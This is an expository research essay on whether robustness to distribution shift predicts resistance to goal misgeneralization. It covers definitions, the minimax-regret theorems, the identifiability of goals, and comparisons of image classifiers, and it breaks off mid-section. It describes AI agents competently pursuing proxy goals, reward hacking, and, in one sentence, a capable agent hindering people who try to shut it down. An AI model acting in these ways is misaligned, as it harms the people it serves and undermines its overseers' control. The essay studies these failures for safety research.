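# Does robustness to natural distribution shift predict resistance to goal misgeneralization?

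## What the two properties are and what prediction would mean

A machine-learning model is robust to distribution shift if it keeps performing well on data unlike the data it learned from. It misgeneralizes its goal if it keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend. Machine-learning researchers have long studied robustness and have built many public benchmarks for it, a large share of them for image classifiers. The first academic papers devoted to goal misgeneralization appeared in 2022, and much of the interest in it comes from people who worry about the safety of very capable AI systems.

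Both properties concern how a model behaves outside its training conditions, so a developer might hope that good robustness scores are also evidence about the model's goal. Developers can test robustness by scoring the model on new data. Testing for a wrong goal is harder because it requires a situation in which the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different behavior, and nobody may know in advance what that situation is. If robustness scores were informative about goals, developers could use a test they already have instead of one that is hard to build.

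### Distribution shift

A model's training distribution is the population of examples or situations that its training data come from. For a classifier that identifies animals in wildlife-camera photographs, it is the photographs that one set of cameras takes, with their lighting, viewing angles, vegetation and mix of species. Distribution shift is a difference between that population and the one the model is later used on.

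*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of ten datasets built around such differences, describes each population as a mixture of domains, such as individual cameras, hospitals or regions of the world. The training distribution is the sum of q_d P_d over all domains, where P_d is the distribution of data from domain d and q_d is that domain's weight. The test distribution is the same sum with different weights. A domain that had zero weight in training may appear at test time, as when ecologists install a new camera, or every domain may be familiar but the proportions may change. In one of the datasets, the task is to classify land use in satellite images, and the training set has far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas. One classifier was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

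A natural shift arises from how people collected real data, without anyone editing the inputs. Koh and colleagues give the example of a tumor detector that learns from tissue slides prepared at a few hospitals and is then used on slides from another hospital, where the staining looks different. A corruption is an artificial change to the input. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, including simulated fog, at five strengths each to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Their score averages over the corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness measures the worst that small changes tailored to one classifier can do. Researchers still use these corruptions. In *SwordBench* (2026), two kinds of noise at the fourth of the five strengths reliably lower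 the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that learned from pictures and their captions.

Robustness to one shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. Koh and colleagues cite image models that withstand corruptions but do poorly on a newly collected dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training on very large datasets has generally improved robustness, but modern language models remain vulnerable to many of the shifts they encounter in use.

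In all these tests, the conditions change but the task stays the same. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, includes this in its definition of a shift, which alters the evaluation but preserves the task's objective and success criterion. A robustness score therefore measures how well the model does at the intended task after the shift. We cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lost its skill or applied it to something else.

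### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when, after the shift, the agent earns little of the reward it was trained to maximize but still acts competently, as though it were maximizing some other reward. To make the second condition exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. The first is that the agent was pursuing a goal. They compute the probability of τ if the agent were pursuing a reward function R, and average over candidate reward functions to get p_agt(τ). The second is that the agent is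 a "device", a fixed rule that maps situations to actions without aiming at anything. Averaging the probability of τ over possible devices gives p_dev(τ). The second condition holds if p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

Langosco and colleagues could compute both quantities in a small grid of squares. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal used to be, and its calculated probability of being a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999. Another policy had memorized a single path and got stuck when the starting square changed. Its probability was 0.07, so under the definition it was a capability failure, meaning that the system had become incompetent. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, and there is no obvious way to decide which reward functions to include or how much weight to give each one. Most experiments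 therefore rely on a simpler judgment that the agent is visibly good at something other than its task.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add a further condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. If it isn't able to, they call the result a capability failure, even if the behavior looked purposeful. They provisionally count a system as able if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data, would get it to do the task well. By their definition, a system has a goal if its behavior amounts to performing some task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents the goal or wants it.

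In their toy example, an assistant infers from Alice's flight bookings how much weight she gives to cost, stops and flying at night. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most. The two bookings in the training data fit the weights 1, −5 and 2 equally well. An assistant that learns this second set still avoids stops, so it reproduces both bookings, but it later books the expensive night flight that Alice would have ranked last. Correcting the weights would be enough to make it serve her, so this is goal misgeneralization. If Alice had instead wanted the trip with the fewest daytime flights, no setting of the three weights could have expressed that preference, and the failure would have been one of capability.

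The feedback in that example was correct, since the bookings were Alice's own, but it was consistent with several goals. A badly written reward is a different problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the observation that human preferences are too complex to write down in full, so AI systems work with objectives that are wrong in some respect. Optimizing such an objective often produces bad outcomes, which the field calls reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by how well the system scores on the reward function it was given. A system that hacks its reward scores highly, while one that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly.

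Applying the rule requires knowing what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store even though OpenAI had tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They first suspected that the model had learned the proxy goal of giving informative answers. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the feedback may have favored this kind of reply. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. Outsiders who study released models routinely face the same uncertainty, because the training data and rewards are mostly secret.

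Researchers also disagree about how widely the concept of goal misgeneralization applies. Shah and colleagues extend it to image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue, a feature that gives the right answer in training but stops doing so later. One such classifier had seen wolves only in snow and labeled any animal in snow a wolf, which they describe as a model with the goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues see only a resemblance, because they find it hard to separate a classifier's capability from its goal. The two are easier to separate in a game, where knowing how the world works is distinct from knowing what earns reward. Decades of work on misleading cues are direct evidence about goal misgeneralization under the wider definition, but only evidence by analogy under the narrower one. The narrower definition is safer for a question about agents, because a classifier only labels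 its inputs and does not act to pursue a goal.

### Robustness as two quantities

The distinction between skill and goal is slightly older than the experiments. In a short 2019 note, *2-D Robustness*, the AI safety researcher Vladimir Mikulik proposed splitting robustness into two axes. The first is how well a system's capabilities carry over to new situations, and the second is how well its objective stays aligned with the one its designers intended. Mikulik was writing about systems that learn to run their own search for ways to reach an objective, but Langosco and colleagues point out that a goal can misgeneralize without such a search.

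A system that breaks down and a system that competently does the wrong thing both get a low score on a single scale. Mikulik thought the competent failure was generally more dangerous, since a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder people who try to shut it down. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, had earlier made much the same distinction between benign failures, in which a system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a new situation, and malign ones, in which it keeps acting intelligently toward an unintended goal. A benign failure involves no hostile aim, but it can still do great harm if the system is in charge of something important.

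Mikulik concluded from the two axes that more robustness is not always good. Robust capabilities help only to the extent that the objective is also robust, and we might prefer that some systems be completely confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. For example, if the flight assistant's weights favor expensive night flights, Alice is worse off the more reliably it finds them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent can be capable across every situation considered and still misgeneralize, provided that two objectives reward the same behavior throughout training and diverge sharply outside it.

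Mikulik also admitted that neither of the two axes had an obvious measure, whereas the usual single number is easy to compute as the difference between performance before and after a shift. One reader of the note suggested measuring the capability axis by inferring from the system's behavior after the shift which reward it seems to be pursuing, training a new system until it does equally well by that reward, and counting the training steps. This assumes that a system's goal can be inferred from its behavior, which other readers doubted because a clumsy planner with the right goal can act just like a skilled planner with a different one.

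Later work has made parts of the picture measurable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) introduces a score for how well a system's behavior fits what one would expect from something pursuing a given objective. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this family mix up a system's drive toward a goal with its ability to reach it. They first test a model on the separate parts of a task and compute from the results how well it could do on the whole if it applied itself fully. Their score is then

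GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (attainable performance − random performance),

so that 1 means full use of the model's abilities and 0 means no better than chance. In one task a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the available blocks with an imprecise instrument. Many models took too few measurements, although they had shown that they could estimate heights well when that was the whole assignment. Most of the eight models in the study fell short of full goal-directedness. The method does pull capability and drive apart, but the goal is one the experimenters hand to the model, and a low score does not show that the model was pursuing another.

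Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closer to Mikulik's distinction. They ask a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues associate bias, the part of a model's error that recurs from one attempt to the next, with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes between attempts, and they call its share of the total error incoherence. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, errors grew more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisier. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble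 industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

Their results make it harder to assume that more capable models fail more purposefully, but they don't show what would happen to a goal after a shift. The main tasks have known correct answers, and none of them puts a proxy goal in conflict with the intended one. Hägele and colleagues also judge that what training rewarded had no serious flaw for these tasks. A consistent error on a science question may also be an ordinary misconception with no goal behind it. Mikulik's second axis, alignment under distribution shift, still has no general measure. Researchers measure it case by case, constructing situations where a particular proxy and the intended goal require different behavior.

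### Three senses of "predict"

Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures, so trivially, a system that did its intended task well under every possible shift could not misgeneralize its goal. But no benchmark covers every possible shift. The practical question is whether robustness measured on certain shifts, such as new hospitals or simulated fog, predicts whether a system will pursue its intended goal under a different shift. "Predict" can mean at least three things here.

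In the weakest sense, robustness predicts resistance to goal misgeneralization if models that rank high on one also rank high on the other. Testing this requires measuring both properties in many models. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this, so any claim about ranking has to rely on comparisons that measure only one of the two properties.

One problem for such a study is that better models tend to be better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine a classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% after a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data only because it started higher, and it loses 14 points rather than 5. They therefore compare models by effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data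 beyond what accuracy on unshifted data would predict. A study of goal misgeneralization would need a similar correction for general capability.

The choice of robustness measure can reverse a ranking of models. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that forecast the paths of moving objects such as cars, scores each model on its performance after a shift and on how little its performance drops. The two rankings are nearly opposite, so a correlation between robustness and anything else could change sign depending on the definition used.

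If researchers only count how often each model misgeneralizes, the least capable models will look the safest. A model whose capabilities fail after a shift cannot competently pursue a proxy goal, and Langosco and colleagues list reasonably robust capabilities among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization. Researchers therefore need to report capability failures separately, or compare models only in situations that all of them can handle.

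A developer deciding what to do next needs a stronger form of prediction, in which a training intervention that raises robustness also raises resistance to goal misgeneralization. Correlation across existing models cannot establish this, since companies with large budgets may produce models that do well on both for unrelated reasons. The right evidence comes from training versions of one model that differ only in the intervention, measuring both properties in each, and repeating this with other random initializations and other models.

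Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, systematically tested how strengthening one behavioral tendency in a language model changes others. They strengthened 24 tendencies, such as cooperation and power-seeking, one at a time in three models, but did not study robustness. The typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect, and the pattern of side effects depended on the training method. When the models learned from written examples, the effect of strengthening trait A on trait B correlated only weakly with the effect of strengthening B on A (0.18). When they learned from rewards, the correlation was 0.56. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so individual effects are uncertain, but the general lesson still applies to robustness. A finding that robustness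 training protects a model's goal would hold for the training method used, but not necessarily for others, and it would not show that training for the right goal makes a model robust.

A proof can sometimes take the place of an experiment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions, one way of training agents yields policies that remain nearly optimal for the intended goal after a shift that separates that goal from a proxy. This establishes an effect on the goal, but the intervention sense also requires knowing whether the same training improves performance under natural shifts.

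Finally, the two properties might go together because they have a common cause inside the model. The leading candidate is underspecification, which means that many solutions fit the training data equally well and the learning method's built-in biases determine which one the model adopts. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this explains both why classifiers rely on misleading cues and why their own agents failed. If so, a classifier that relies on the background and an agent that runs to the right would both have learned the feature that was easiest to learn.

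To show that the two properties share a cause, researchers have to identify the cause and vary it by itself. They might make the intended feature easier or harder to learn while holding the rest of the training fixed, or find the part of a network that carries a cue and disable it, and then check that both robustness and the learned goal change. This evidence would justify more confidence about new models and new shifts than a correlation could, because researchers could use it to predict when the link should break. It might still not provide a simple safety test, because the two properties could share a cause and move in opposite directions. For example, a preference for easy features keeps a model steady under shifts that leave those features reliable, but leads it to pursue a proxy under a shift that makes them unreliable.

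## Theory: when one kind of robustness implies the other

Suppose two goals call for the same behavior in every situation during training. A system earns the same reward whichever goal it pursues, so the rewards don't show which one it has learned. This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of data from the same source can single out one answer. The flight assistant had this problem with its two sets of weights, and more bookings of the same kind would not have helped.

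*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the condition exactly. Training is ambiguous between two objectives if, under every training distribution, the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. For example, suppose a system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts, and the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples. A system that reports whether the code is correct will then give the same answers on those examples as one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that selects for performance alone may produce either system.

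The outcome then depends on the method's built-in, or inductive, bias. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favor a proxy goal in many cases, because proxies are often easier to learn. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or it may bring reward more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

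It is hard to predict which goal a given bias will favor. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They trained 96 of the agents for a second stage, usually with a different target. They then placed every agent in mazes that held two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape generally influenced the choice more than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues had found that color mattered more in a similar maze.

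The order of training also mattered. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features of the first target, even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more strongly and learned much less about the second target's new features. Swapping the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences significantly. These were toy mazes, but the results show that a system's goal can depend on parts of its training history that you can't infer from its performance on the latest task.

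### When pursuing the proxy is good enough

In practice, training often includes a few situations that separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyzes what happens when these situations are rare. In its running example, the intended goal is for a mouse in a maze to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner in training, so going to the corner is a proxy goal.

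A level is one complete specification of the maze, including the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Let V_R(π, θ) be the return that policy π can expect in level θ if the goal is R, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The regret of the policy in that level is its shortfall from the best possible return:

G_R(π, θ) = max V_R(π′, θ) − V_R(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′.

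A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the mouse has no reason on that level to stop heading for the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than C on the intended goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, for example, a mouse can walk to the corner and stay there without eating.

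The dangerous kind of shift makes distinguishing levels more common, raising them from a fraction α of levels in training to a larger fraction β after deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero, and the harm is greatest when β is close to one.

Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximize average return over the training levels. Since training never finds the exact optimum, the analysis assumes only that training ends with a policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal after deployment and falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than βC.

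The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy everywhere and, where several policies are optimal for the proxy, follows one that does badly on the intended goal. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole return. Those levels make up a fraction α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α. After deployment, the policy loses more than C on a fraction β of the levels.

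For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and the shortfall C is 0.8. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance. If every level after deployment is distinguishing, the same mouse loses more than 0.8.

Now suppose the developer adds random noise to the pixels in every training level, hoping to make the mouse more robust. The noise does not move the cheese, and as long as the mouse can still make out the maze, the best route to either destination stays the same, so the share of distinguishing levels is still 1%. The mouse that heads for the corner still loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 afterwards, but it now also finds the corner in noisy images. On a corruption benchmark that adds noise to ordinary training levels, it would come within 0.01 of the best possible score.

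Varying the wall colors, the lighting or the layout of the maze would have the same limitation if the cheese stayed in the corner. Such variation could still influence which goal the mouse learns, but Theorem 1 does not cover this effect. For instance, noise that hid the cheese but left the corner easy to find might make the proxy even easier to learn.

If the cheese is moved more often in training, the tolerance can rule out a mouse that heads for the corner in every distinguishing level. That mouse loses more than 0.8α in training, which exceeds the tolerance in this example once α reaches 2.5%. But a mouse that heads for the corner in only some of these levels could still meet the tolerance. If 10% of training levels were distinguishing, it could ignore the cheese in a fifth of them, perhaps those where the cheese is in the bottom right, and lose at most 0.02. After a shift to levels of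 only that type, it would again lose more than 0.8. A high average return therefore doesn't rule out failures in a group of situations that is rare enough in training.

Theorem 1 proves that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that heads for the cheese is also within the tolerance, and the theorem does not model the inductive bias that would favor one mouse over the other. Small design choices can affect that bias. In one of the paper's maze experiments, repeating a decoy object's position in more of the agent's input channels made misgeneralization more likely under standard training.

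### Robustness to the worst case

The same paper proves that a different training objective rules this failure out. The developer minimizes the regret an adversary can cause by choosing the levels, instead of maximizing the average return over a fixed set of levels. Theorem 2 states that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its return on the intended goal is within ε of the best after any shift among the levels the adversary can choose.

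The adversary could choose exactly the mix of levels that the policy will meet after deployment, so the policy's regret on that mix cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each one. With a tolerance of 0.02, the policy's regret after deployment is therefore at most 0.02. The mouse that always heads for the corner has a worst-case regret above 0.8, so it fails this test however rarely the cheese is away from the corner in ordinary training.

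The converse also holds. Any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must approximately minimize worst-case regret. In this setting, robustness does imply resistance to goal misgeneralization. But robustness here means near-optimal performance on the intended goal in every level, including every level where pursuing the proxy would lead to different behavior. A benchmark that tests only noise or new hospitals measures a much narrower kind of robustness, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model that does well on it will resist goal misgeneralization.

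Even a worst-case test can fail to detect goal misgeneralization if the adversary minimizes the mouse's return rather than maximizing its regret. The adversary can then choose a maze in which a wall blocks the way to the cheese. Every policy gets a return of zero there, so the mouse that heads for the corner has the same worst case as any other. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because a policy has no regret in a maze where no policy could have done better.

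Theorem 2's most important assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If a faulty sensor also gave reward whenever the mouse reached the corner, ignoring the cheese would produce no regret in training, and the adversary would have no reason to choose those levels. The paper acknowledges that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a related theorem about systems that answer questions. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that is optimal under all shifts gives the answers the evaluator would approve, including the mistaken ones. The fault is in the reward, so this is not goal misgeneralization as defined here, but the theorem shows that robustness does not protect against training on the wrong task.

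The developer must also be able to train in distinguishing levels, although nobody has to know in advance which levels they are or what the proxy is. A simulator may make this realistic for a robot. But if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, no way of choosing among them will help, and the developer needs another approach, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

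The guarantee also assumes that the policy can see everything relevant about its level. If two equally likely rooms look the same to the agent, but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, an agent that can open only one door can't get its average regret below one half. The adversary can keep presenting this pair of rooms, and once the agent's regret on other levels is below one half, the objective gives it no incentive to improve there. The guarantee for those levels weakens by the same amount, although a refined version of the objective can address this.

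Finally, the adversary has to be good at finding high-regret levels. If the levels it finds fall short of the worst case, the bound loosens in proportion to the gap. In the paper's experiments, practical versions of the method resisted goal misgeneralization better than standard training in most cases, but they sometimes failed.

### Better skills with the wrong goal

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have shown that an agent that acts optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. But as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, their theorem takes the agent's objective as given. So it lets us infer from an agent's robustness that it has an accurate model of the world, but not that it has the intended goal.

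*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why an accurate model of the world can make things worse. It describes an agent with two learned parts. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward for a state. To choose actions, the agent imagines several action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, and uses the reward model to rate the results. PlaNet, an agent that other researchers built in 2018, plans this way.

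Improving an agent's transition model should reduce capability failures, but if its reward model has a systematic bias, the agent will plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods which normally improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the goal is wrong.

Suppose the mouse's reward model favors the corner, and its transition model is so poor that it gets lost in 40% of unfamiliar mazes. A better transition model reduces this to 5%. In a test that uses new layouts but keeps the cheese in the corner, the success rate rises from 60% to 95%, which is a large gain in robustness. But when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse now reaches the corner in 95% of mazes instead of 60%, so the better transition model has turned capability failures into goal misgeneralization.

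The argument is most convincing for agents with separate reward and transition models. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could also plan toward goals it represents internally, but they call the extent to which existing networks do this an open question. The argument also assumes that the reward model keeps its bias while the transition model improves, but training that improves one may well improve the other.

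In some cases, one kind of robustness would imply the other. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lies on a yellow tile, and it learns to look for yellow instead of cheese. If the tile under the cheese is gray in a new maze and nothing else is yellow, the mouse wanders aimlessly, which looks like a capability failure. If there is a yellow tile somewhere else, the mouse walks straight to it and ignores the cheese, which looks like goal misgeneralization. Both failures come from the same misleading cue. Training with tiles of random colors would prevent both, because the mouse would have to recognize the cheese itself.

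Langosco and colleagues propose a remedy of this type, which is to train in diverse environments and look for predictors of reward that stay reliable across all of them. Other researchers developed this method for classifiers with misleading cues. It can only work if the misleading cue predicts reward less reliably in some environments than in others. If the cheese lay on yellow in all of them, yellow would be just as reliable a predictor as the cheese.

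The yellow tile example is consistent with Theorem 1. Mazes with the yellow tile and the cheese in different places are distinguishing levels. Randomizing the colors makes these mazes common, but adding pixel noise creates none. The mouse with the better transition model also had no new evidence about its goal. So we should expect an intervention that improves robustness to protect against goal misgeneralization when it also breaks the correlation between the proxy and the reward. If it only makes the agent better at navigating, it may have no effect on the goal or may help the agent pursue the proxy more effectively.

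Greater capability could also help indirectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeats the warning of Ngo and colleagues but points out that more capable AI systems should also be better adversaries. They could find or create rare situations in which a policy has high regret, and developers could then train the policy on them. This benefit depends on developers using the extra capability to search for failures.

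### Whether behavior can separate skill from goal

These arguments assume that a system's skill and its goal are different things. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) cast doubt on whether anyone can tell the two apart by observing behavior. Their paper is about inferring what humans want, but the argument applies to any system observed from outside.

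They describe a system by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy: π = p(R). The planner contains all of the system's competence and biases. An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can be defined to output π no matter which reward function it is given. A mouse that walks to the corner may be competently pursuing the corner, pursuing the cheese with a planner that always looks in the corner, or trying to avoid the corner and choosing the worst possible action at every step.

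Watching the mouse in more mazes does not necessarily help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the complete policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not necessarily help either, because they show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. One absurd explanation pairs a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the system does. For every sensible explanation, there is also an equally simple one that reverses both the reward function and the planner, so that the system tries to get as little of the opposite reward as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which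 behavior alone cannot supply.

The claim about simplicity is open to dispute. The absurd explanations are short because they start from the shortest description of the policy, but that description might be the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that it is not. A similar argument would seem to show that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because reversing two signs barely lengthens a program. Ruling it out requires the modest assumption that systems tend to seek their rewards rather than avoid them.

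Another reply is that assumptions are necessary, but researchers have good grounds for making them. In the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, one commenter noted that people can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and that researchers can experiment on a system by prompting it differently or training it further. If a few extra levels were enough to make the mouse go to the cheese wherever it was, it presumably already had the skill to get there. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the extra training may have either changed the mouse's goal or corrected a false assumption about where cheese is found.

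For some agents, a description in terms of goals also predicts behavior well. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would tend to choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. They separately recorded how often an agent reached neither object before time ran out, to distinguish failures to navigate from preferences. The result shows that assuming agents tend to choose what they value can help predict choices that the researchers held back. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method starts from that assumption.

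Langosco and colleagues use another assumption of this sort to distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization. They take their comparison of agents and devices from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018), an attempt to formalize an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and that the better choice depends on the system. Physics is the simpler explanation for a falling stone, but for a program that plays Go, "it is trying to win" is far simpler than a long list of the numbers in its network.

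Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They start by giving the two types of explanation equal probability. In their experiments, they assume that an agent chooses one of the best actions for its goal with some fixed probability and makes a mistake otherwise. Bayes' rule then combines p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ), the average probabilities of the observed behavior under the two explanations:

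P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

In their small grid world, a device could see only the square in front of it and remember its last action, while an agent pursued one of four colored balloons. A system that follows the walls fits the description of a device, and one that takes an efficient route to a balloon fits that of an agent.

When Langosco and colleagues apply this comparison after a shift, they can also calculate a probability for each candidate goal, but they have to specify how an agent with a given goal would behave. One common choice assumes that a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann say this kind of assumption about rationality is unavoidable. A mouse that wants the cheese but always looks in the corner would count as pursuing the corner, because the method does not include planners that make that mistake.

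Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's starting assumptions and call their definition of agency relative. Some systems, such as a thermostat, fall near the boundary because they are about as easy to describe by a rule ("if it is too cold, turn on the heating") as by a goal ("keep the room at this temperature"). The same could be true of a game-playing agent that always runs to the right, since "keep moving right" is both a simple rule and a simple goal.

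*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their comparison only in small grid worlds. It tries a related approach in more complex environments. The score from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* may scale more easily to large neural networks.

The difficulty affects how researchers classify a failure, but not the guarantee in Theorem 2. The theorem bounds the return a policy can lose on the intended goal, whether the loss comes from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. An experimenter can also measure return in distinguishing levels without deciding which goal the agent is pursuing. The classification matters when the return is low and the developer has to choose a remedy. A better transition model would help a mouse that is lost, but not one heading for the corner.

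## Comparisons of many image classifiers on corrupted and natural shifts

If a good score under one ordinary shift does not predict a good score under another, we have less reason to expect it to predict which goal a system will pursue. Image classification is the easiest place to check whether scores under different shifts predict each other, because researchers have given hundreds of classifiers the same large set of tests.

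### Effective and relative robustness

Later studies of this kind followed the design of Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 classifiers that recognize ImageNet's categories under 213 conditions. Their baseline was 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet's usual training photographs without any technique meant to improve robustness. Most of the others either used such a technique or were trained on much more data.

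Seven of the conditions were natural shifts. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's test set. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two more test sets consist of single video frames, and another two use a classifier's worst answer among neighboring frames that look alike to a person. The last, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong.

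Their formula for effective robustness corrects for general accuracy as follows. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of classifier f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy that a standard model with ordinary accuracy x would typically reach. They estimated it by fitting a straight line to the standard models, after stretching both scales so that the step from 98% to 99% counts for more than the step from 50% to 51%. Effective robustness is then

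ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

In their example, the first classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 after the shift, and the second's fell from 0.90 to 0.76. Suppose standard models with an accuracy of 0.80 before the shift typically score 0.72 after it, and those with 0.90 typically score 0.82. The first classifier's effective robustness is then 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03, and the second's is 0.76 − 0.82 = −0.06. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, so someone who only wanted correct answers would choose it.

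Effective robustness can therefore rise while a classifier gets worse. Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a classifier f′ that uses some robustness technique with the same classifier f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A technique that turned the second classifier in the example into the first would raise effective robustness by 0.09, but its relative robustness would be −0.01. A useful technique has to score above zero on both measures.

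### Robustness to corruptions and robustness to natural shifts

Accuracy on the original ImageNet test predicted accuracy under most natural shifts very well. For the standard models, the fitted line explained nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% on ObjectNet. It explained the least, 83%, on one of the video sets, probably because that set's categories match ImageNet's poorly. Nearly every classifier did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, although people do about equally well on both.

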